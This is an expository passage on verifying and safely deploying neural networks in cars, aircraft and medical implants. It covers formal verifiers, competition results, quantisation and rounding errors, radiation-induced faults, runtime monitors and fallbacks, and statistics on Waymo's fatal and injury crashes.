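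Nobody knows a method that avoids this growth for every network. Katz and colleagues argued that the problem is NP-complete, which places it among the hardest problems whose solutions are easy to check. A counterexample is easy to check, since one only has to run the network on it. To show that finding one can be hard, they built networks that encode a famous logic puzzle. The puzzle is a list of clauses, each naming three statements of which at least one must be true, and the task is to find truth values that satisfy the whole list. If 1 stands for true and 0 for false, a single ReLU can check a clause:

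1 − ReLU(1 − (q₁ + q₂ + q₃))

equals 1 if at least one of the three statements is true and 0 if none is. Adding up the results for all the clauses gives the length of the list exactly when every clause holds. A verifier that was fast on every network would therefore be fast on every such puzzle too.

*Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks* (2021) found flaws in the original proof but confirmed that reachability is NP-complete, and extended the result to networks with a single layer. *Iterated Narrow Networks* (2026) proved the same result for ReLU networks only four units wide. Making a network shallow or narrow is therefore not enough to avoid the worst case.

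The worst case need not be typical, and practical verifiers try to rule out most possibilities without checking each one. The leading tool is alpha-beta-CROWN, which combines linear bound propagation with branch and bound. For a ReLU whose input could be positive or negative, any line through the origin with a slope between 0 and 1 is a valid lower bound. The tool tunes these slopes, the "alpha" of its name, to make the final bound as tight as it can. If the bound is still too loose to prove the property, the tool picks one of these units and splits the problem by the sign of its input. Plain bound propagation handles each unit separately, so it would not carry the new assumption to the others. *Closing the Loop* (Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett, 2026) explains that the "beta" numbers carry it over by attaching a tunable penalty to each assumption. A graphics processor can bound many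 of the resulting subproblems at the same time.

One good bound can eliminate a branch and all the cases beneath it. The tool's developers keep finding ways to prune earlier. In Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, they describe a technique that cut both the size of the problem and the running time by more than half on one control task.

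### The collision-avoidance networks

Much of this field developed around ACAS Xu, an embedded collision-avoidance system for drones that advises an aircraft to turn left or right, weakly or strongly, or reports that it is clear of conflict. Its designers had worked out the best advice for each situation and stored it in a table of more than 2 gigabytes, which raised concerns about memory on certified aircraft hardware. As a possible replacement, researchers trained 45 small networks that together need less than 3 megabytes. Each network has 300 ReLUs and takes five numbers as input: the distance to the other aircraft, two angles and two speeds.

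Katz and colleagues note that earlier certification work included 1.5 million simulated encounters, but they considered this insufficient to rule out faulty advice from a network. They wrote a verifier, Reluplex, that extends the simplex method, a standard algorithm for linear programming. It starts by assigning trial values to all the units, temporarily allowing some ReLUs to have outputs that do not match their inputs. It then repairs these ReLUs one at a time, and considers positive and negative inputs to a unit as separate cases only after repairing that unit five times. In many of their runs, splitting about a tenth of the ReLUs into cases this way was enough to settle the rest.

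The researchers checked ten properties, each on one to 45 of the networks. One was that if the other aircraft is near and approaching from the left, the network advises a strong right turn. Reluplex took just over five hours to prove this for the network concerned. Another property limited the score for "clear of conflict" when the other aircraft is far away and much slower. Reluplex proved it for 41 networks in about 110 hours in total and ran out of time on the other four.

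One property failed on one network, where Reluplex found an input on which the advice was inconsistent with the original table. Simulations had already shown signs of this discrepancy, and the researchers planned to remove it by retraining. A different property failed on 35 networks, but the researchers judged the behaviour acceptable because the networks are biased towards repeating their previous advice. The mistake was in the property, and a verifier cannot check whether a property is the right one to require.

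### The 2026 competition

Since 2020, researchers have compared their verifiers in an annual competition. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) lists 13 tools and 3,618 problems. Each problem consists of a network, a property and a time limit. The organisers ran all the tools on rented computers of equal cost. A tool earned 10 points for a correct proof or a valid counterexample and nothing for leaving a problem unsolved. It lost 150 points for a wrong answer, so guessing would raise its score only if more than 15 in 16 guesses were right.

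Alpha-beta-CROWN came first, solving 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track (94%) and all 245 in a second track of less widely supported problems. The runner-up, Vibecheck, solved 3,108 in the main track with no wrong answers. Its two developers built it in two months with the AI coding tool Claude Code. Three tools can now each solve all 186 ACAS Xu problems in less than two minutes per problem, although some originally took days. Speed matters because a proof applies to only one set of weights, so engineers have to repeat it whenever they retrain the network. They can automate this, unlike a human review.

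The largest network, an image classifier called VGG-16, has 138 million parameters, and alpha-beta-CROWN proved all 18 properties posed for it. The properties covered changes ranging from a single pixel to the whole image. The table gives the same tool's results on the problems closest to driving and control.

| Problem set | What the network does | Proved | Violated | Unsolved | Share solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
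| ACAS Xu | Advises a drone how to avoid another aircraft | 139 | 47 | 0 | 100% |
| Adaptive cruise control | Controls a car's speed behind another car | 34 | 16 | 0 | 100% |
| Aircraft taxiing | Steers from generated camera images | 59 | 1 | 0 | 100% |
| Distance to a car ahead | Estimates distance in generated images | 8 | 12 | 1 | 95% |
| Small YOLO | Detects objects in images | 66 | 0 | 6 | 92% |
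| Traffic signs | Classifies photographs of road signs | 0 | 36 | 9 | 80% |

A problem counts as solved even when the tool finds a counterexample, so solving it does not mean the network is safe. For the traffic signs, the tool solved 80% of the problems but did not prove any network robust at any of the chosen photographs and limits. The percentages also do not estimate how often verification would succeed on a real car. People chose these problems to compare tools, and the team behind alpha-beta-CROWN proposed seven of the 24 main problem sets, including the YOLO one. For that set, the team replaced most of a well-known object detector with a much smaller network that takes 52-by-52-pixel images. In the crossing example, the detector trained on JAAD did worst on pedestrians 50 to 75 pixels tall, who would barely fit into such an image.

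The scoring also leaves some doubt about individual proofs. A tool loses points for a wrong proof only if another tool finds a valid counterexample. In a set of 200 problems about vision transformers, a newer type of image network, the winner proved 123, while a tool called ACT reported all 200 as proved and got full marks. The proposers had already removed every problem for which a standard attack found a counterexample, so the remaining problems were unlikely to expose a mistake. Elsewhere in the competition, ACT received ten penalties for answers that were wrong or lacked a valid counterexample. Its 77 additional proofs may be correct, but the competition provides little evidence that they are.

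In the cruise-control results, Alpha-beta-CROWN proved 34 of the 50 properties, while two other tools reported 17 violations. These total 51, so at least one property was both proved and reported as violated, yet the organisers penalised no tool. Their rules accept a counterexample that works only within a small rounding tolerance, without counting it against a tool that proved the property. Because computers calculate with finite precision, rounding can change the verdict when a result is very close to the limit. The organisers eventually want to require each tool to output a proof that a separate program can check, which would settle cases like ACT's.

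### Proofs about a whole control loop

A proof about a network on its own covers one decision at a time, but a collision depends on a series of decisions and on how the aircraft or car moves between them. Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, point out that most work on the ACAS Xu networks had ignored this. They analysed the networks together with the motion of the two aircraft, dividing the possible situations into small cells and working backwards from collisions. They found encounters in which an aircraft that followed the networks' advice would collide, which years of proofs about individual pieces of advice had not ruled out.

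To study the loop, engineers describe the system's state x by a few numbers, such as positions and speeds, and write down how it changes in one time step. In the form that Akinwande and colleagues use,

x(t+1) = x(t) + [F(x(t)) + B·u(x(t)) + e]·Δt,

where u is the network, F describes the physics, B determines how the network's output acts on the state, e is a disturbance such as a gust of wind, and Δt is the length of the step. A reachability proof begins with a box containing every allowed starting state. The verifier bounds what the network can output anywhere in that box. It then moves the box forward through the physics, which gives a new box that must contain every state the system could be in one step later. *Parallel Differentiable Reachability for Learning and Planning with Certified Neural Dynamics* (2026) describes the same alternation for continuous motion, with the network's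 output held constant until its next decision. If no box ever touches the set of unsafe states, the system is safe for as many steps as the verifier has followed.

Adaptive cruise control is one of the standard test problems. Six numbers describe the state, and the controller is a network with five layers of 20 ReLUs. Akinwande and colleagues' tool, CLIPPER, proved the safety property over 50 time steps in half a second. Four older tools needed between 10 and 111 seconds, and a fifth was inconclusive. The network is far smaller than one that processes camera images, and it receives the state directly as numbers. The proof also concerns a simplified car that moves in discrete steps.

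CLIPPER certified six of the eight test problems in which the required property holds. None of the tools compared could certify the other two, a quadrotor with 12 state variables and a docking spacecraft with only four. One difficulty is that each box is slightly too large and the excess accumulates. Suppose that the true set of states is a square that turns by 45 degrees at each step. The smallest upright box around the turned square is 1.41 times as wide as the square, and the verifier has to start the next step from that box. After ten steps the box is 32 times as wide as it should be, and will probably overlap an unsafe state even if the system could never reach one. CLIPPER splits the boxes to limit this excess. Other tools use more flexible shapes, which accumulate less excess but usually require more computation per step.

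*Vancomycert* (2026), a case study on drug dosing, presents a network that adjusts doses of the antibiotic vancomycin as a patient's drug levels and signs of infection change. It argues that tools that follow the system step by step cannot give guarantees without a time limit, because errors accumulate. This limitation matters for any device that treats a patient for months or years. The project provides a formally verified controller and a mathematical model of how the drug moves through the body and acts on the infection. The guarantee holds for patients who respond as the model predicts, so a clinician would still need evidence that a particular patient does so.

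One way to get a guarantee without a time limit is to find a set of states S that the system can never leave once it starts there. Rueß and Burton wrote this condition for emergency braking as EB(S) ⊆ S. The verifier has to examine only one step, so no errors accumulate.

*Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic* (2024) applies this idea to networks. Engineers first prove, without any network, that the system stays safe as long as every control action passes a certain check. They then use a verifier to determine whether the network would choose an action that fails the check in any state in S. If the verifier proves that there is no such state, the system is safe after any number of steps. *Verification of Neural Network Control Systems in Continuous Time* (2024) uses a different method to cover unlimited time in a study of an aircraft taxiing system. It divides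 the states into cells and uses short reachability proofs to find which cells can lead to which others.

### Why nobody can write down "all pedestrians"

The main objection to these proofs is that the set X is hard to define. On the road, the property that matters is that the network detects every pedestrian. To prove it, an engineer would need to define a pedestrian in terms of pixel values, but nobody has such a definition, which would itself be a perfect pedestrian detector.

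Local robustness avoids the problem by starting from a photograph that a person has already labelled. But the box around that photograph contains only slightly altered versions of it. It doesn't contain a different pedestrian, or even the same pedestrian one step further to the left, because moving a dark coat across a bright wall changes some pixels almost from black to white. Proofs for 10,000 photographs therefore cover only 10,000 tiny boxes, and the image of the next person to cross the road will almost certainly be outside all of them.

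Robustness is also different from correctness. If a network misses the pedestrian in the original photograph, a robustness proof shows that it also misses the pedestrian in every slightly altered version. Such a proof is weak evidence of safety by Bloomfield and Rushby's measure, because a verifier could prove an unsafe detector robust too.

Training a network to be provable over larger boxes makes it less accurate. Ladner and colleagues include results for image classifiers trained to be provable on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small pictures. With changes of up to 2/255 of the full brightness range, one of these networks classified 83.5% of the pictures correctly and was provably robust on 66%. A network of the same design trained for changes of up to 8/255, still only about 3% of the range, classified 57% correctly and was provably robust on 35%. No carmaker could accept such a loss of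 accuracy in a pedestrian detector.

Counterexamples are less vulnerable than proofs to the objection that a verifier checks only a narrow range of inputs. When a verifier finds a tiny change that makes a network misread a traffic sign, the failure is real however narrow the range, and engineers can study it or retrain the network. The change might never occur by chance, though. A proof over the same range rules out one type of error near one photograph, which is useful if the concern is sensor noise or an attacker who can alter the image slightly.

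Researchers have tried to make X more meaningful by describing changes to the scene instead of changes to pixels. These semantic perturbations include moving the camera, tilting an object or changing the distance to a car. One set of problems in the 2026 competition concerns a camera that shifts or turns slightly in a room, and the best tools solved 99 of the 100 problems, 93 of them with proofs. However, the shifts are on the order of 0.00001 metres, and the car in the crossing example moves more than 50,000 times that distance between two frames.

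Larger changes require a model that can generate images of the scene. For the distance problems in the table, a generator network produces an image of a car at a requested distance, with four further inputs that vary the surroundings. A second network estimates the distance from the image. The verifier treats the two as one network with five inputs, so X becomes something like "a car between 20 and 21 metres ahead, in slightly varying surroundings", which is much closer to what an engineer wants to claim. But the proof covers only images that the generator can produce. If it never produces an image of a man carrying a mattress, the proof does not apply to him. The semantic gap now lies between the generator and the world, and someone has to argue from other evidence that the generated images represent the street well enough.

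The objection is much weaker for networks with a few physically meaningful inputs. Anyone can define the set of states in which another aircraft is within a certain distance and approaching from the left, because distance and angle are already inputs. X can even include every state in which the designers allow the system to operate. The same approach could suit an implanted device that decides from a few measurements, such as heart rate and its recent change. The proof then depends on whether the inputs are right. Enlarging X can allow for a distance error of up to a metre, but not for a pedestrian whom the detector has missed.

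Another reply is to verify a monitor instead of the perception network. In the design that Rueß and Burton describe, a learned component proposes an action, and a conventionally built monitor checks whether the action is safe. If it isn't, a switch hands control to a simpler controller verified by traditional methods. The learned component can then be as complicated as its designers like, since the vehicle's safety no longer depends on its proposals. The check in *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic* could serve as such a monitor for networks too large for a verifier. A monitor works well for errors of control, such as braking too late for an obstacle that the car has detected. But if it reads the same list of objects as the planner, it will approve driving on when a pedestrian is missing from the list. To catch such errors of perception, the monitor needs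 a source of information that does not fail together with the camera network, such as a separate radar.

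## Safe operation on the device: computing errors, monitors and fallbacks

Tests and proofs usually cover the network as its developers trained it, but a car or an implant runs a converted copy on a small chip. There, the arithmetic is less precise, each output must be ready by a deadline, and radiation occasionally corrupts the memory. Engineers have to show that the copy behaves like the original and decide what the device should do when it doesn't.

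### Fewer bits per number

Training software usually stores each of a network's numbers in 32 bits. Before installing the network, engineers often convert it to 8-bit integers, which take a quarter of the memory and allow cheaper arithmetic. Tesla designed one of its Autopilot computers for networks converted in this way, according to *Scalable Verification of Quantized Neural Networks (Technical Report)* (2020). The conversion, called quantisation, replaces each number a with an integer

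q = round(a / s), limited to the range −128 to 127,

where s is the step between neighbouring values. A large step makes the rounding coarse, while a small one cuts off the largest numbers.

Que, Liu and Yao (2026) faced this choice in *FALCON* when they put a network that maps the free and occupied space around a car onto a small embedded board. In one layer, 99.9% of the numbers were no greater than 6.0, but the largest was 206.6. Covering the full range would have required a step of about 1.6, leaving only five levels for that 99.9%. The researchers instead capped the numbers at 32, which reduced the step to 0.25 and gave the same 99.9% about 25 levels. The network on the board then achieved 92.8% of the full-precision version's score.

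The accuracy lost to quantisation varies a great deal between networks. In Karimov, Imani and Kazakov's *Quantization Robustness to Input Degradations for Object Detection* (2025), 8-bit versions of the YOLO object detectors ran about 1.5 to 3.3 times as fast as the originals, and their mean average precision was about 3% to 7% lower. A large YOLO detector trained on street scenes lost much more in Karjol and Hanna's *Edge AI for Automotive Vulnerable Road User Safety* (2026). Its score fell from 0.595 to 0.456, while the score of a detector a quarter of its size fell only from 0.533 to 0.502. A team that compared the two only at full precision would have chosen the large detector, even though it scored lower than the small one after quantisation.

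Conversion can also fail without warning. Shin (2026), in *Is INT8 Portable?*, loaded a quantised image classifier onto chips from several makers. Qualcomm's software ignored the step sizes supplied with the network, and accuracy fell from 75% to 0.5%, although the program compiled and ran without an error message. Another maker's software rejected the network, which is much safer. Repeating the verification on the final computer, as AMLAS requires, would expose the Qualcomm error immediately.

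### When rounding breaks a proof

Floating-point numbers, the usual 32-bit format, are also rounded. They keep 24 significant binary digits, so 2²⁴ + 1 does not fit and becomes 2²⁴. The order of a calculation can therefore change its result, as an example based on Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity's *No Soundness in the Real World* (2025) shows:

(2²⁴ + 1) − 2²⁴ = 0, but (2²⁴ − 2²⁴) + 1 = 1.

A network adds long lists of numbers, and chips that do many additions at once may add them in a different order between machines, or even between runs. Szász and colleagues proved that a verifier can correctly bound the exact result and still miss a result that the installed program produces.

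Rounding can also make a proven property false. In exact arithmetic, the function x / (|x| + 1), which some networks use in place of a ReLU, never decreases as x grows. Manino, Farias and colleagues computed it in 32-bit arithmetic in *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) and got 0.9375 at x = 15 but only 0.93749994 at x = 15.0000029. A verifier that examined the program code could in principle catch this error. The researchers tested eight such verifiers on 912 small neural-network programs. On average, the verifiers gave the right verdict on 11% of the programs, the wrong one on 3%, and none on the rest.

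*Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (Murray, 2026) tests how much rounding errors matter for ordinary networks, using three image classifiers. A certifier that assumes exact arithmetic had declared them robust around particular images. Murray found false certificates, but only for changes to the image of about two millionths or less. A search at the limits normally used for these classifiers found none. Murray then altered the networks so that very large numbers cancelled out inside them. This barely changed their accuracy, but between 0.25% and 7.9% of the certificates could then be shown to be false. Ordinary training probably doesn't produce such networks, but the certificates were of the same type in both cases and did not show which networks had been altered. Murray's remedy is a certifier that also calculates how far rounding can move the outputs,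 and it still takes only milliseconds per image.

Quantisation rounds far more coarsely than floating-point arithmetic. Lechner, Žikelić and colleagues note in *Quantization-aware Interval Bound Propagation for Training Certifiably Robust Quantized Neural Networks* (2022) that a network proved robust in floating point can lose that robustness in its 8-bit form, so engineers need a proof about the 8-bit network itself. In theory, finding that proof is even harder than the NP-complete problem verifiers already face.

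Rounding causes enough trouble in practice that the organisers of the annual verification competition changed their rules in 2026. Earlier rules let a counterexample violate the stated limits by a small tolerance. Ladner and colleagues explain that this changed the problem being solved, so one tool could prove a property while another "refuted" it with an input just outside the permitted set, and both could count as right. The input must now lie exactly within the set, and the organisers run the network on it with a fixed version of one program. A tolerance of 0.0001 remains, but only for the output. When an output is that close to the limit, whether the network satisfies the property can depend on the software and the chip.

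### Deadlines, power and memory

At 60 km/h a car travels 1.7 metres in a tenth of a second. To show that a program will always produce its output in time, engineers want to know its worst-case execution time, the longest it can take on a given chip for any permitted input.

The running time of a circuit that always performs the same steps is easy to calculate. One of the circuits that Que and colleagues built needs 688,023 clock cycles, so at 200 million cycles a second it finishes in 3.44 milliseconds, whatever the camera input. Graphics processors are harder to predict because they schedule work as they go and share memory between tasks. Que and colleagues timed an image network over 100,000 frames on several machines. The slowest frame took 1.5 times as long as the median on their board, up to 4.4 times as long on Nvidia's Jetson Orin, an embedded computer, and 23.6 times as long in the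 worst run on a data-centre processor. Even the 1.5 figure comes from measurement, so a longer run could contain a slower frame.

Their board therefore also has a watchdog, a timer that sends out the previous map of the surroundings if a result takes longer than 100 milliseconds. The old map is shifted to allow for the car's movement and marked as stale. The watchdog acted 421 times in 300,000 frames, and every frame produced some output within 110.2 milliseconds. Que and colleagues point out that the stale map cannot contain a pedestrian who has just come into view. The timing test used a substitute workload. The full six-camera system needed about 1.3 seconds per frame, in which a car at 60 km/h travels 22 metres.

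Accuracy tests do not show whether a model answers on time. Swami (2026), in *Architectural Isolation as a Timing Safety Primitive for Edge AI Medical Devices*, ran an image network on the main processor of an embedded computer, with a limit of 100 milliseconds per answer. When other programs competed for the processor, the answers stayed the same, but the average delay rose from 14.5 to 104 milliseconds, and one answer in a hundred took 165 milliseconds or more. The delay stayed below 11 milliseconds on the same computer's graphics processor. Swami did not test an implant, but any device that treats a patient in response to a signal could have the same fault.

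A carmaker can often solve a timing problem with a bigger computer. The FALCON board has 4 gigabytes of memory and draws up to 6.6 watts, and a car can easily power something much larger. An implant's designer has no such option. A pacemaker-sized battery holds roughly 3 watt-hours. If it has to last ten years, the average power available is

3 watt-hours / 87,600 hours ≈ 34 microwatts,

and the FALCON board would empty it in 27 minutes. Memory is scarce too. A brain stimulator for epilepsy that US regulators approved in 2013 stores up to 30 minutes of recordings and looks for seizures with three simple measures of the signal, according to *A Review of Microelectronic Systems and Circuit Techniques for Electrical Neural Recording*. Such a device has little room for a large network, let alone a second one to check the first.

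### Corrupted bits

Particles from cosmic rays can flip a bit of memory from 0 to 1 or back, and the effect depends on which bit flips. In a floating-point number, a few bits store the exponent, which sets the number's size. If the highest of these flips in a weight of 0.5, the weight becomes about 1.7 × 10³⁸ and can overwhelm the network's other values. In an 8-bit integer, a single flip changes the value by at most 128 steps. *From Arithmetic to Logic* (2026) ranks floating point as the most fragile common format for this reason. Quantisation to integers therefore makes a network more resistant to bit flips, although it complicates proofs.

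A corrupted network can give wrong answers while running at its normal speed. Memon, Graczyk and colleagues (2026), in *Proton Irradiation Characterization of an Open-Source ML Accelerator*, aimed a proton beam at a board that was repeatedly classifying the same ten pictures. In one episode, the board gave 39 consecutive answers at normal speed, all naming a class to which none of the pictures belonged. A watchdog that checks only timing would not have detected this fault. The beam was far more intense than natural radiation, so the experiment shows what such a fault can look like but gives little indication of how often one would occur on a road.

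Bradley and Normand (1998) reported 22 flipped bits in 284,672 days of use of implanted defibrillators, or about one per 35 years of device operation. ANZCDACC's *Device* (2017), a notice from an Australian and New Zealand advisory committee on heart devices, describes a later, fatal case in which radiation had corrupted two adjacent bits in a defibrillator. The device delivered a pulse that set off a lethal rhythm, and its treatment for such rhythms was disabled. This had happened in one of 37,000 devices, and the committee put the risk at about 1 in 300,000 over five years. It advised against replacing devices as a precaution while the maker, Boston Scientific, prepared a software correction.

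Engineers protect memory by storing extra bits that reveal a change. The simplest check records whether a group of bits contains an odd or even number of ones, so it can't detect two flipped bits in the same group. Stronger codes detect double errors but use more memory and power.

### Recognising a doubtful input

A monitor can check for late answers or corrupted memory against an exact standard, but deciding whether a scene is too unfamiliar for a network is much less clear-cut. One method, out-of-distribution detection, records the network's internal values for the training images and measures how far a new image's values lie from them. Another estimates uncertainty by running several separately trained networks and treating disagreement as a warning. A single network's confidence score is a poor substitute because it is often high even when the answer is wrong.

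A monitor can also watch the driving conditions instead of the image. Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance (2025), in *Enhancing Uncertainty Quantification for Runtime Safety Assurance Using Causal Risk Analysis*, designed such a monitor for a self-parking car. They began with the hazard of hitting a pedestrian and traced which conditions, such as fog, poor light or speed, make the detector more likely to miss one. A probability model combines the current readings with what the engineers know about the detector's data and tests to estimate how likely the detector is to work properly and how uncertain that estimate is. The monitor could warn of a likely failure in fog, but not of one caused by an unusual sight on a clear day, such as a man carrying a mattress.

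They also used simulated drives to learn the limits of safe operation automatically, and one result shows why a person should review such limits. For fast driving in heavy rain, the learned rule treats the car as within its limits when the fog value is below about 2,600 and outside them when it is higher. The paper measures fog by visibility in metres, so the rule, read literally, allows driving in thick fog and forbids it in thin fog.

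Any such monitor has a detection rate, the share of unfamiliar scenes it catches, and a false-alarm rate, the share of ordinary scenes it wrongly flags. Because unfamiliar scenes are rare, even a monitor with a low false-alarm rate can raise mostly false alarms. Suppose one scene in 10,000 is unfamiliar, and a monitor catches 95% of those and wrongly flags 1% of the others. In a million scenes, it catches 95 of the 100 unfamiliar ones and raises about 10,000 false alarms, so more than 99% of its alarms are false. If the car stopped in traffic at every alarm, the monitor could cause more harm than it prevented. Slowing down a little is less disruptive, so the car can do it often.

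### Handing over to a simpler controller

Rueß and Burton describe a design, sometimes called Simplex, in which a monitor can switch control from a learned component to a simpler controller. It must switch while the simpler controller can still prevent harm.

For a car approaching a stationary obstacle, and a learned controller that is not allowed to accelerate, the condition for leaving the learned controller in charge is

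d > vT + v² / 2a,

where d is the distance to the obstacle, v the speed, T the longest possible delay before the brakes respond to the next check, and a the braking rate. With the figures from the crossing example (16.7 m/s and 5.6 m/s²) and a delay of 0.1 seconds, the switch must act at 26.6 metres. If the car may have to rely on one stale map, the delay doubles and the distance becomes 28.2 metres. With a delay of 1.3 seconds it would be 46.6 metres. The simple controller can therefore be correct and still fail if nobody has established the worst-case delay.

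The rule also depends on the distance d, which comes from perception, so it cannot help with an obstacle the car has missed. This is why self-driving cars usually have more than one way of detecting obstacles.

### Why two channels can fail together

Suppose a car has two separate channels for detecting pedestrians, and each misses one pedestrian in 1,000. If the misses are independent, both channels miss the same person once in

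1,000 × 1,000 = 1,000,000

encounters. Now suppose that 10% of each channel's misses have a cause that affects both. Engineers call this a common-cause failure. If p is the failure rate of one channel and β the shared portion, the chance that both fail is about

βp + ((1 − β)p)² = 0.0001 + 0.00000081,

or roughly once in 10,000 encounters. That is a hundred times worse than independence would give, and almost all of it comes from the shared causes. Adding a third channel would hardly help if the same causes affected that one too.

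Two networks trained on similar data can fail on the same inputs for many reasons. The JAAD videos contain no fog, umbrellas or waterproof jackets, so two detectors trained on them would both encounter these for the first time on the road. If the labellers overlooked people behind parked cars, both detectors would learn to overlook them. Some pedestrians are also hard to see, and a dark coat at night leaves few useful pixels for any network that uses the same camera. Ordinary software has a similar problem. In 1986 John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested 27 versions of one program, written separately by different people, and found that they failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have if their failures were independent.

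Running the same network on two computers protects against a different danger, such as a corrupted bit in one of them. But quantisation can make the computers disagree even when neither is faulty. Shin ran one 8-bit classifier on pairs of different chips, and they agreed on only 958 to 965 of 1,000 images, although the 32-bit version gave identical answers every time. Overall accuracy was about the same, so an accuracy test would not show the difference. A safety check that compared the two answers would report a fault on about one image in 25 when nothing was broken. Two processors that used the same integer routines agreed on all 1,000 images, but both would still make every mistake the network makes.

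Combining two different kinds of sensor, such as a camera and a radar, is more promising. Radar doesn't need daylight, and dark clothing doesn't affect it. But heavy rain can weaken both sensors, and both may miss a child behind an SUV. Engineers need to measure β rather than guess it, by running both channels on the same difficult scenes and counting how often they fail together.

### Stopping, or carrying on

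A fallback must bring the system to a safe state. In the University of York's *Human control of AI and autonomy* (2019), John McDermid contrasts systems that can switch off with systems that must keep working until they reach a state of minimum risk. A stock exchange can suspend trading in a share automatically, but a car may need several tens of seconds to reach the roadside, and a ship may need days to reach port. McDermid considers the need to keep working the hardest requirement to assure, because the system has to operate safely while part of it has failed. A car that has lost its main camera network must still find a gap in the traffic, so its fallback needs its own working sensors, brakes and steering. The car may request help from a remote assistant, but it has to stay safe until an answer arrives.

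Stopping is not always safe for a car either. It can be hit from behind on a motorway, or block an ambulance. In October 2023 a human driver in San Francisco struck a pedestrian and knocked her into the path of a driverless car run by Cruise, then General Motors' robotaxi company. The Cruise car hit her and stopped, then tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet. According to Cruise's recall report, it tried to pull over because its software had misclassified the collision as a side impact. Pulling over is normally a good minimal risk condition, but here it made her injuries worse.

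An implant can't always respond to a fault by stopping, as a car can by pulling over, because withholding treatment can be as harmful as giving the wrong one. Someone whose heart does not beat reliably may faint or die without a pacemaker, so the device needs basic settings that keep it pacing. Plettenberg, Berenjkoub and colleagues (2024), in *Effects of Cosmic Radiation on Cardiac Implanted Electronic Devices*, exposed pacemakers and defibrillators to neutrons and found that several had reset to a "suboptimal safety mode". They could reprogram most of the devices afterwards. An adaptive brain stimulator could similarly return to a constant level of current that a clinician had chosen earlier, which might work less well but would have known effects on that patient.

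A fallback is harder to design for a defibrillator, because it is unsafe either to shock every fast rhythm or to ignore them all. A sensible fallback for a learned detector would be a simple rule, such as treating any heart rate that stays above a set threshold. This rule would catch most lethal rhythms, but it would also shock some people whose heart rate was high only from exercise.

Someone also has to find out that the device has switched. *Influence of radiotherapy on cardiac implantable devices and leads* reports 54 courses of radiotherapy in patients with cardiac implants. Two devices reset themselves, both during treatment with neutron-producing beams. An alarm revealed one reset, but staff discovered the other only when they checked the pacemaker afterwards.

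## What test miles and crash records can show

Driving on real roads tests the whole vehicle at once and can reveal failures that nobody thought to test for, such as a camera and a radar missing the same pedestrian in heavy rain. But serious crashes are rare, so a fleet has to drive a very long way before its record is good evidence about them.

### Miles without a death

Suppose a fleet has driven n miles without a death, and let r be the true chance of a death per mile. The chance of such a clean record is

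(1 − r)ⁿ ≈ e^(−rn).

The larger r is, the luckier the fleet must have been. Statisticians usually rule out any value of r that would give so clean a record less than 5% of the time. The largest value that remains satisfies e^(−rn) = 0.05, which means that rn = ln 20 ≈ 3. With 95% confidence, the rate is therefore at most

3 / n.

Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of RAND, a US research institute, worked out what this means for road deaths in *Driving to Safety* (2016). They used a US rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. To show that its own rate is no higher, a fleet would need

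3 / (1.09 × 10⁻⁸) ≈ 275 million miles

without a death. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 mph would take twelve and a half years to cover that distance.

A fleet that has had deaths can still pass the test, but it has to drive further.

| Deaths so far | 95% upper bound on the rate | Miles needed to show a rate below 1.09 per 100 million |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.00 / n | 275 million |
| 1 | 4.74 / n | 435 million |
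| 2 | 6.30 / n | 578 million |
| 3 | 7.75 / n | 711 million |

Passing the test shows only that the death rate is below the average for human drivers. Measuring the rate to within 20% would require observing about 96 deaths, because the random error, as a percentage of the count, shrinks slowly as the count grows. At the human rate, 96 deaths correspond to 8.8 billion miles of driving.

Waymo reports that its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. That is almost exactly RAND's distance, but its cars had been involved in two fatal crashes. In January 2025, a speeding vehicle in San Francisco hit a line of stopped cars, including an empty Waymo car, and a passenger in one of the other cars died, Shaban reported for NBC Bay Area. In September 2025, a motorcyclist in Tempe, Arizona, ran into the back of an empty Waymo car that was yielding to a pedestrian.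 Another driver then ran over and killed the motorcyclist, according to Boing Boing's *Waymo autonomous vehicle involved in fatal accident in Tempe Arizona* (2025).

A third death followed in August 2026, after the period the record covers. A driver in Dallas hit a man crossing the street, and the impact pushed him into a Waymo car coming the other way (FOX 4, *Pedestrian struck by 2 vehicles, including Waymo*). Westword, a Denver newspaper, reported that Waymo's cars were not considered at fault in any of the three deaths.

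Two fatal crashes in 271.3 million miles give an upper bound of 2.3 per 100 million miles, about twice the rate that RAND used. The two figures are not quite comparable, because RAND's counts deaths and Waymo's counts the company's cars that were in fatal crashes. A two-car collision that kills one person adds one death but puts two vehicles in a fatal crash. Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) provide a better comparison in *Rise of the machines*, a study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which US insurers fund. In four urban areas where Waymo operates, they counted 4,895 human-driven vehicles in fatal crashes over 222 billion miles, excluding freeways. At that rate of 2.2 per 100 million miles, human drivers would have been in about six fatal crashes over Waymo's distance.

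Two deaths is fewer than the six expected from human drivers, but a fleet exactly as dangerous as human drivers would have two or fewer about 6% of the time. The evidence is therefore encouraging but just short of the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance. Waymo does not report deaths as a separate category because it considers its mileage too small for a statistically significant result.

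### Waymo's injury record

Injuries are common enough to compare Waymo with human drivers. The table compares Waymo's crashes with the number Waymo estimates average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas. It counts crashes regardless of who was at fault. The totals in the first three rows are derived from the percentages and differences that Waymo publishes.

| Type of crash | Expected from human drivers | Waymo | Difference |
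|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | −95% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | −82% |
| Any reported injury | 1,024 | 183 | −82% |
| Injury, vehicles meeting at an intersection | 404 | 15 | −96% |
| Injury, single vehicle | 72 | 2 | −97% |
| Injury to a pedestrian | 93 | 7 | −93% |
| Injury to a cyclist | 65 | 9 | −86% |
| Injury, front of one vehicle into rear of another | 169 | 88 | −48% |

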